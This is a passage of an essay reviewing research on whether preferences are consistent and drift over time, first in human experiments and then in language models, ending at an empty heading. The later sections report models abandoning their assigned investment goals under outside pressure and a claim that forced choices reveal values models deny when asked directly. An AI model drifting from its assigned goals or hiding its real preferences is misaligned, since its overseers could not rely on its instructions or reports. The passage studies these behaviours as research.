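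### How long the effect of a choice lasts

Early studies disagreed about when a choice changes preferences and whether the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on smell preferences, describes two of them. In one, Frey and colleagues asked people to rate books immediately after a choice or 3, 10 or 30 minutes later. The difference between chosen and rejected books appeared immediately and stayed constant. In the other, Walster asked people about jobs and found no change immediately after the choice. After 4 minutes, people liked the rejected job more and the chosen job less, which she attributed to regret. After 15 minutes the pattern had reversed, and after 90 minutes preferences were the same as before the choice.

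Both studies used the traditional design that Chen and Risen criticised. Even if preferences never changed, the flaw they identified would produce about the same apparent change at every delay. Frey and colleagues found this pattern, so their result could be entirely an artefact. The flaw can't explain why Walster's result appeared at some delays but not others, though chance differences between small groups could.

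Better evidence of a lasting change comes from an experiment that the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues published in 2012. Participants rated holiday destinations before and after making hypothetical choices between them, and again two and a half to three years later. The choices still affected the final ratings. Participants' earlier preferences could not explain the effect, which occurred only when they had made the choices themselves. This comes close to preference drift, since nobody had set out to change their taste in holidays and choosing gave them no new information about the destinations. But the choices had no consequences, whereas people who actually visit the place they choose also learn something about it.

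### Explaining a choice one did not make

Perhaps people come to like what they chose because they treat the choice as evidence of what they like. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people often lack direct access to the reasons for their choices and work them out afterwards from what they did, much as they would for someone else. It describes a taste test in which people picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched the jams, and participants then had to explain their choice. They justified a choice they hadn't made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

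In 2014 Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether misleading people about which option they chose influences what they choose later. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and picked the face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter covertly handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. When participants saw the same pairs again, they were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had switched the faces.

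Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't apply here. In a free-choice experiment, the choice reveals an existing preference for the chosen item, which can make the item appear to gain from being chosen. In Johansson's experiment, the item that gained was one the participant had turned down, so any earlier preference should have led her away from it. The second choice came soon after the first, though, and she may just have wanted to give the experimenter a consistent answer.

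In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested for a longer-lasting effect on political attitudes. They altered people's answers to a questionnaire, asked them to explain the altered answers, and still found a shift in attitudes a week later. A false belief about one's past opinions can evidently outlast the conversation that produced it. The academic who keeps a record of her decisions would face the same danger if someone tampered with it, because she uses it to decide what to prefer next.

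### The same dilemmas a week later

When someone's answer changes after a choice or a trick, an experimenter needs to know how often it would have changed anyway. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people in Britain and the United States six dilemmas in which a person could sacrifice one life to save five. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, in the same order but with new names for the characters.

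Between the two sessions, people gave a different number 49 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of the time they moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not just small adjustments around the middle. Just over half of the participants reversed their answer to at least one dilemma, and hardly anyone did so on more than three. The correlation between the sessions was 0.66, similar to the figures for other questionnaires about morality.

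To test whether people had changed their minds for a reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back after another week, and 241 gave usable answers. The odds of reversing an answer between the second and third sessions were about five times as high for people who had reversed one between the first two as for people who hadn't. Someone who had been persuaded should have kept the new opinion.

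About 16 per cent of the participants said they had changed their minds about some dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. They accounted for about 17 per cent of the changes in rating between the first two sessions and 19 per cent of the reversals, so they changed their answers about as often as the other participants.

These results count against drift as well as persuasion, because a preference that had drifted would also have stayed changed for at least a week. The pattern looks more like that of people who had no firm opinion about some of the dilemmas and answered them afresh each time. It doesn't rule out drift in a minority, because a few lasting changes could easily go unnoticed among many temporary ones.

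### What noise alone would look like

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish between answers that vary because two options are close and preferences that themselves change. The standard way to describe the first kind of variation is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person gives each option a score, and the option she prefers leads by d. Her chance p of choosing it satisfies

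ln(p/(1 − p)) = d.

If her scores never change and she answers independently each time, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Lead of the preferred option | Chance of choosing it | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Answers can therefore change a good deal even when preferences are completely stable. If noise alone causes the changes, two answers should differ as often after ten minutes as after ten days, and changes should be most common when the agent values the options almost equally. If preferences drift, answers should differ more as the time between them grows.

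### Repeated decisions about kidneys

We can check these predictions against two studies of kidney transplants. In the earlier one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order each time. The study had two parts, in which 19 and 52 people answered enough questions to be included.

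In the larger part, one difficult pair consisted of an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and an obese patient who would gain 20. The first had an elderly dependant and had waited two years longer, while the second would be able to work twice as many hours. Participants were almost evenly divided. On average, each participant gave their own most common answer 86 per cent of the time. For pairs where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was over 99 per cent.

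This kind of figure makes people look steadier than a comparison of two sessions would. Someone who chooses the first patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable by this measure. But her ten answers form 45 pairs, and the two answers differ in 16 of those pairs (36 per cent).

Participants don't seem to have changed their answers by mistake. Those in the larger part of the study had to confirm each choice before it became final, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for people with fixed preferences.

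Boerstler and colleagues nonetheless concluded that participants changed how they made decisions. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then measured how often pairs of models would choose the same patient. In the larger part of the study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of different people.

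They also did the same for a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule. Her models agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are not enough to work out a rule exactly. Real people's models disagreed 20.4 per cent of the time and the simulated participant's 11.4 per cent, so more than half of the disagreement could come from the method. The proportion is similar in the smaller part. Changing preferences are one possible explanation for the other 9 points. Another is that people apply the same weights every time but waver on close calls, which would make their answers noisier than the simulated participant's and lead models trained on them to agree less. The 9 points are an upper limit on what changing preferences could explain only if the simulated rule was about as easy to learn as people's real ones.

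### Signs of drift in a larger group

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with many more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on the pairs they found harder.

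The range of 6 to 20 per cent can't by itself show that anyone's preferences changed between sessions, because it combines changes within a session with changes between sessions. If people contradicted themselves as often within twenty minutes as they did over a week, all of it could be noise.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence from models of each person's sessions. The more time between two sessions, the less the models agreed, which noise alone wouldn't explain. But the correlation was only −0.12, so time explains very little of the disagreement. About half of the participants, those who answered the repeated pairs most consistently, also came to rely more on a few of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, but they may also have tired of comparing eight characteristics 60 times, in which case their old way of choosing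 might come back after a rest.

Among the 153 least stable participants, the total change in the weight they gave to each characteristic rose steeply with every session. This doesn't necessarily show strong drift, because the total adds up the squares of all the changes so far and can never fall. It would rise even for someone whose weights went up one day and back down the next. Better evidence of drift comes from models that Keswani and colleagues trained on one session of these participants' answers. For three of the four sessions used for training, the models tended to make more mistakes the later the answers they had to predict. The result for the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

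Most of the change in these studies could therefore be noise, with a small amount of real drift in some people. Two weeks is a short time for moral preferences to change, and the participants were not accountable to patients, so neither study provides much evidence about how a transplant surgeon's preferences might change over a career.

A person who picks a different patient each time may be indifferent between them, or she may have a preferential gap, like the collector who can't rank the egg against the album. If she still switched between the patients after one of them stood to gain an extra year of life, her inconsistent answers would probably come from a gap that stayed the same in every session.

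## Whether people revise their choices when shown an inconsistency

People often contradict themselves without noticing. An experimenter who points out the contradiction and lets them choose again puts them in roughly the position of an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own preferences. Armstrong expected such an agent to become consistent because it would otherwise lose money or power. The experimenters don't exploit people's inconsistencies to take their money, so people who become consistent do so because consistency or an argument for it appeals to them, or because they think the experimenter wants it.

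### Savage changes his mind

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make some hypothetical choices between lotteries. In the best-known version, the prizes are in millions of francs, and they are easiest to compare as 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins the draw:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
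| W | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| X | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose W over X but Z over Y. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under W as under X, and the same under Y as under Z. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, his version of the independence axiom, outcomes that are the same under both options should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, W is identical to Y and X is identical to Z, so anyone who picks W should also pick Y. In terms of utility, preferring W to X requires 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and preferring Z to Y requires the reverse inequality.

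Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage violated his own principle, then convinced himself that he had made an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. A very prudent person may want the fortune that W guarantees, but Y and Z are both long shots, so between those she may as well go for the bigger prize. Savage's change of mind is weak evidence of how other people would respond, since he had built a theory on the principle.

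### Arguments for and against

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether 29 people who had no theory to defend would revise their choices. Each participant chose between lotteries like Allais's, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and then chose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) note in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that few people revised their choices, even though the experimenters had explained the violations to them. Violating the independence principle remained the most common pattern, and the participants don't seem to have been trying to please the experimenters. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to show which argument was more persuasive.

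In 2024 economists at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version in which 147 people chose between lotteries for real money. Participants who had obeyed the principle read Allais's argument for violating it, and those who had violated it read Savage's argument for obeying it.

| First choices | Argument they read | Obeyed afterwards | Violated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 obeyed | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
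| 60 violated | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

Sixty-five people switched between obeying and violating the principle, but the switches nearly cancelled out, so 86 people obeyed it afterwards compared with 87 before. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (W and Z in the example) and the reverse (X and Y), which has no well-known defence. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse.

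The economists argue that people weren't just following instructions, because Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers and Allais's only 36 per cent. This isn't conclusive, because every participant read an argument, so we don't know how many would have switched without one. Someone choosing at random would also obey the principle half the time, so some of Savage's 32 converts may have been answering more or less at random. Random answering explains Allais's converts less well, because it would have produced both patterns of violation about equally often, but 31 people moved to Allais's pattern and two to the reverse.

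### Asking people which axioms they want to obey

Slovic and Tversky's participants heard an experimenter argue for the axiom after they had made their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, which axioms they wanted to obey. They presented each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Participants could let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C.

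Participants then chose between lotteries that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Whenever someone violated a rule she had adopted, the researchers showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what she was paid. Besides transitivity and independence, there were four rules:

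- Consistency, in a narrow sense: someone who picks one lottery over another picks it again whenever the same pair comes up.
- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks a lottery from a set of three still picks it when one of the other two is missing.
- Dominance: if one lottery gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount, she picks that one.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else doesn't change her choice. Allais's lotteries test this rule.

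The last three columns of the table are percentages of the violations. They don't always add up to 100, because some people changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that were still inconsistent.

| Rule | Adopted it | Adopters who violated it | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
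| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time, dropped the rule 13 per cent of the time, and left the inconsistency in place 37 per cent of the time. Excluding the 194 violations of dominance, people changed their choices about 59 per cent of the time.

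Dominance was the most popular rule, yet it was the one people were least willing to correct their choices to follow. Perhaps they didn't see how it applied. The three rules with the lowest correction rates all involve mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to follow, and Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants rejected the corrections or failed to understand them. Some people may also have got tired. In another version of the experiment, where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33 per cent of inconsistencies unchanged the first time they faced a given rule and 65 per cent the last time.

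The figures for transitivity are the most relevant to the academic with cyclic preferences. Most people wanted their choices to be transitive, but many of them made choices that weren't. When they saw this, they usually changed their choices, without any threat of losing money. This supports Armstrong's prediction better than anything in Slovic and Tversky's experiment.

### Whether people were only following rules

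To test whether participants would follow any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. For transitivity, the opposite was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A, which is the academic's cycle. On average, only 11 per cent of participants adopted one of these rules. When their choices conflicted with it, they dropped the rule 35 per cent of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20 per cent of the time, though nobody changed their choices to fit the cycle.

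People who adopt a silly rule may be unusual, so a fairer comparison uses only those who adopted both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 40 per cent of violations and to fit the opposite in 19 per cent. If the 19 per cent reflects a general readiness to follow rules, about half of their changes to fit the axiom had some further cause.

The result was weaker online. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence and its opposite on 500 people recruited through the website Prolific. Three quarters adopted independence and one quarter its opposite. But when participants had violated a rule they adopted, they changed their choices for 31 per cent of violations, whichever of the two rules it was. Independence was the hardest axiom to understand, and online participants tend to pay less attention, so this may only show that the method doesn't work well with confused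 people.

The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. The more reflective participants were no more likely to side with the axiom than against it, and Savage and Allais were similarly divided. This is a problem for the view that reflection leads people to accept the axioms.

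Another problem with measuring consistency after this kind of revision is that participants could revise only choices that violated a rule. Suppose some people have no firm preference and change their answers whenever they get the chance. Some of their inconsistent answers will become consistent by luck, while their consistent answers stay fixed. The opposite rules help to control for this, but a better test would have let people reconsider their consistent choices too. Nielsen and Rehbeck left this out because they expected participants to get tired.

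People can sincerely correct the same inconsistency and end up with different preferences. In one example, a participant picks a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but picks the chance of $6 when the $7 lottery isn't offered. She can become consistent by picking the chance of $10 both times or the chance of $6 both times, and the rule doesn't favour either. The experiment doesn't show whether people with the same inconsistency tend to resolve it in the same way. Participants also revised each violation separately, so correcting one could create another.

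### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

The 2026 working paper *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* identifies only a handful of recent experiments on whether violations of axioms are mistakes. It separates those that first ask people to endorse axioms in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from those that confront people directly with their violations, as the Osnabrück economists did. The two approaches produced different results for closely related axioms, and there are at least two possible reasons.

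One possible explanation is that people find a rule more attractive in the abstract than in a case where following it means giving something up. It is easy to agree that a shared part of two lotteries shouldn't matter, but harder to apply this when the shared part is what makes a fortune certain. The other is that participants at Osnabrück could read a good argument for violating the principle. People who had violated it in the direction the argument didn't defend behaved much more like Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. Sixteen of them switched to obeying it, and only two people switched the other way. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw no defence of their violations, so they may have corrected some that they would have kept if they had read Allais's argument.

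The way researchers display the lotteries could also matter. The table of tickets above makes it obvious that W and X have 89 tickets in common, which is much harder to see in a list of probabilities. The table also clearly shows that someone who chose X and drew ticket 1 would have won 100 million with W. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* proposes to test whether people are more likely to regard their choices as mistakes when the display makes such comparisons easy.

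### Retirement savings in different frames

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investment choices for their retirement. Some of the choices were framed differently but were equivalent under the axioms of expected utility. The researchers then showed the students where their answers conflicted, in steps small enough to seem self-evident, and let them reconsider. On average, the students' new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms.

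The exception involved regret. In the 2021 version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues say it involves a counterfactual reference point, meaning that people compare what they have with what they might have had. Many people apparently care about such comparisons even after being told why the theory ignores them. The exception is also some evidence that the students weren't simply trying to please the researchers, since they could have done so here too. But unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck, Benjamin and colleagues pointed out violations of axioms that the students had not first chosen for themselves, which may have put more pressure on them to agree.

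People who revise their choices to be consistent across frames may still settle on answers that depend on which frame they saw first. Suppose a student would put 40 per cent of her savings into shares under one description and 60 per cent under another. She can make her answers agree at 40, at 60 or anywhere in between. If students who start with the first description usually settle on 45, and those who start with the second usually settle on 55, every student is consistent but the order still affects the result. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign the starting frame at random and compare the two groups' final answers.

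The researchers want to treat the revised answers as a better guide to what people really prefer. In a 2022 summary, Benjamin calls this a key assumption of the method. The assumption is reasonable when a student says she misread a question, but less so when she had no settled preference and picked one of several ways to make her answers agree.

### Learning from markets

Outside experiments, people seldom have someone to point out their inconsistencies, but Charles Plott, who introduced the path independence condition, suggested that repeated buying and selling may have the same effect. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he set out the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but don't necessarily act on them in unfamiliar situations. According to the hypothesis, with enough practice and good enough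 incentives, they discover what they want, and their choices come to reflect it.

In a common inconsistency called preference reversal, someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher value on the long shot. For example, she might choose a 90 per cent chance of $4 over a 10 per cent chance of $40, but value the first at $3.50 and the second at $5. She then prefers the long shot to $4 for certain, $4 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, so her preferences form a cycle. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether reported that such inconsistencies disappeared in market-like experiments with competition and feedback. But in 2009 Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer found that some kinds of market experience could also create new inconsistencies.

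Even when a market makes people consistent, they may not have discovered their own values. In 2003 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden proposed the shaping hypothesis, that people instead adjust their values towards the prices they see. They tested it in repeated auctions of lotteries, looking at the gap between what people will pay for a lottery and what they will accept to give it up. People's bids tended to move towards the price in the previous round. In these auctions, a person does best by bidding what the lottery is worth to her, so someone who had discovered her own value would have no reason to follow the price.

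The difference between the two hypotheses is easy to miss in a single market. Suppose a woman first bids $12 for a lottery, and after each round moves her bid a quarter of the way towards the latest price. If the price stays at $8, her next two bids are $11 and $10.25, and by the sixth round she bids about $8.95. If the price stays at $20, she bids about $18.10 by the sixth round. In either market her bids settle, and if sellers adjust in the same way, the gap between buying and selling values closes. The value she settles on depends on the price, much as the prices in Ariely's experiment depended on social security numbers, but an observer of only one market would think she had found her true value.

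Following the price can be sensible when other people know more about what is for sale. A buyer who sees that everyone else will pay only $8 for a used car may suspect that it has a fault. But the participants knew the lotteries' prizes and probabilities, so they couldn't learn anything from the price about what they might win. If the woman still valued the lottery at $18.10 when asked a month after leaving the market, her preference would have drifted.

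## What tests of language models show about consistency and drift

People in experiments get tired, remember their earlier answers and may try to please the experimenter. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it, can answer thousands of questions and start each one with no memory of the others. This makes cycles and order effects much easier to measure. Because a model may lack states of mind, "preference" here describes only how it chooses.

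### How researchers measure a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. They asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

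The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs where the preference was still unclear. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible to the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, one ranking describes the model well.

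The table compares GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with a program that answers at random. The paper gives the chance of a cycle as a logarithm, which is converted to a percentage here.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Left-out choices that the utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |

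The random program scores above 50 per cent on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.

Mazeika and colleagues report that, across 23 models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, gave firmer answers (a correlation of 0.87) and had preferences that fit a utility function better (0.76). These models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. For the largest models, the rate of cycles was below 1 per cent.

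The researchers treat firm answers as a sign of completeness, but the sign is imperfect. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and still get the lowest score. A model with preferential gaps would have to choose a letter anyway, so its gaps could easily go unnoticed.

More capable models also moved towards hyperbolic discounting, which can make preferences inconsistent over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, and a hyperbolic curve fitted models' choices better as capability rose. The researchers asked only about delays starting from the present, so they couldn't test whether models would abandon their plans in the way Strotz described.

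The newest models in that study date from 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting with seven later models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Each ranking covered a single topic, such as policies or saving lives in different countries, so this doesn't show that one ranking would fit a model's choices across topics.

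### When a model always picks the same letter

GPT-4o answered A when Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 as option A and a car as option B. It also answered A when they swapped the two. Averaging over both orders makes a model like this look indifferent:

| Behaviour | Chooses the money when it is A | Chooses the money when it is B | Overall share for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the money | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
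| Always answers A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about 50% |
| Slightly prefers the money but usually answers A | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 55% |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o was indifferent between the money and the car, and expressed this by always answering A when it had to choose. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B in similar cases. Across many models, the fitted utilities predicted choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

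This shows that a position bias can coexist with real preferences but isn't strong evidence of indifference. The last row of the table describes a model with a weak preference and a tendency to answer A. Averaging would improve the fit for that model too, because it cancels that tendency.

The model might also have a preferential gap. Adding $1 to the $3,000 would help test this, as it did with the Fabergé egg. If the model kept answering A until someone added several hundred dollars, it would have either a gap or a habit strong enough to hide a small preference. The sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two.

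### Other ways of asking

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, so that "not at all important" came first instead of "very important", or asked for a number rather than words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

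In another experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied whether the model compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the scale had, whether the model gave reasons first, and whether it played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Each variation significantly changed the ratings on at least three of six cultural dimensions. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a coach and a manager could look for different things in a letter, but that reason doesn't apply when only the order of a list of answers is reversed.

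Khan and colleagues also retested the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked the model to compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and found unequal preferences, much as the earlier study had. When they added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues would probably not be surprised by the neutral answers, because they note that a model may deny ranking nationalities when asked outright. They think its many forced choices reveal values that it doesn't admit to. Khan and colleagues think models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format. The neutral answers alone can't decide between these views, since a model could give them because it values all lives equally or because its developers trained it not to rank nationalities. A useful test would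 keep the neutral answer as an option and ask the model whether to save ten people in one country or eleven in another. A model that valued lives equally would choose the eleven whichever country they were in.

*Utility Engineering* also contains evidence of stability. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question or replaced A and B with other labels. This is compatible with the survey results, because a model can consistently prefer a cure for a disease to a coffee mug and still waver between "rather important" and "very important". In most of their tests, Khan and colleagues also set their models to always give the most likely answer, so a change in probability from 51 to 49 per cent could reverse an answer.

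### One ranking or several

If a model's inconsistencies are only noise around one ranking, its choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven models that anyone can download, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people a runaway car might kill, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atoms. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels. Even with wording and order held fixed, every model violated the condition by more than chance would explain in every category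 it was tested on. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but would strongly prefer to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

This contradicts *Utility Engineering* less directly than it might seem to, because that study's formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B almost every time, B over C about 60 per cent of the time, and A over C about 69 per cent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the averages rank A first and C last. But the formula can't produce a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete.

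The two studies also compared different kinds of options. Many of the 500 outcomes are far apart in value, while two jokes or two potential victims may be close, so cycles should be more common in the later study. The utilities' overall accuracy of 92 per cent leaves room for many cycles, because an 8 per cent error rate across all 124,750 pairs would mean almost 10,000 errors.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Its majority choices could then form a cycle even if no single ranking contained one, much as voters with consistent preferences can produce a cycle when they vote. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted choices better than a single one. The effective number of rankings, which would be 2 for a model that used two rankings equally often, was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B on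 the moral dilemmas.

Some of these rankings may reflect different ways of guessing rather than different sets of values, since it took nearly five to describe the small model OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, a question of fact. Gemma 4 31B violated transitivity in the moral dilemmas even though the mixture included only one ranking there, so something other than multiple rankings must explain at least some of the violations.

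Models can also be inconsistent when they judge what someone else would want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These were the models' estimates of a person's preferences, so they reveal little about what the models themselves would choose.

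### Whether the preferences affect what a model does

A ranking that fits a model's answers may not influence anything else the model does. After fitting the models' utilities, Zhou and Ackerman asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told a model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered.

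The work done for the preferred outcome was better 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models weren't already doing their best, because telling them how important it was to do well produced the better work 76.8 per cent of the time. An expected utility maximiser with the fitted utilities should have worked harder for the outcome it preferred, if it believed the offer and expected effort to help. The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, but the result still makes it risky to infer what a model will pursue from its answers about imaginary outcomes.

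*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies models' choices between real tasks. It notes that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate consistency in revealed preferences. It also lists Anthropic's reports on the revealed preferences of Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's preferences shift during a long session by inserting their questions into records of unrelated programming work. The utilities it assigned to seven outcomes stayed almost constant over ten checkpoints. A harder test is whether a model keeps pursuing a goal while other people urge it to do something else.

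Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the model invested according to its goal, compared with the share when there was no pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent counted as a drift of 0.2.

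Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with simple instructions to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with simple instructions to minimise emissions. It nearly disappeared when the instructions also said that the assigned goal was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other completely.

Even with these stronger instructions, most models had trouble when they had to pursue profits first and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including some where the profit phase lasted 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku performed between these two. Models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

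To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The models therefore seem to imitate their earlier behavior. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

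### Newer models and inherited drift

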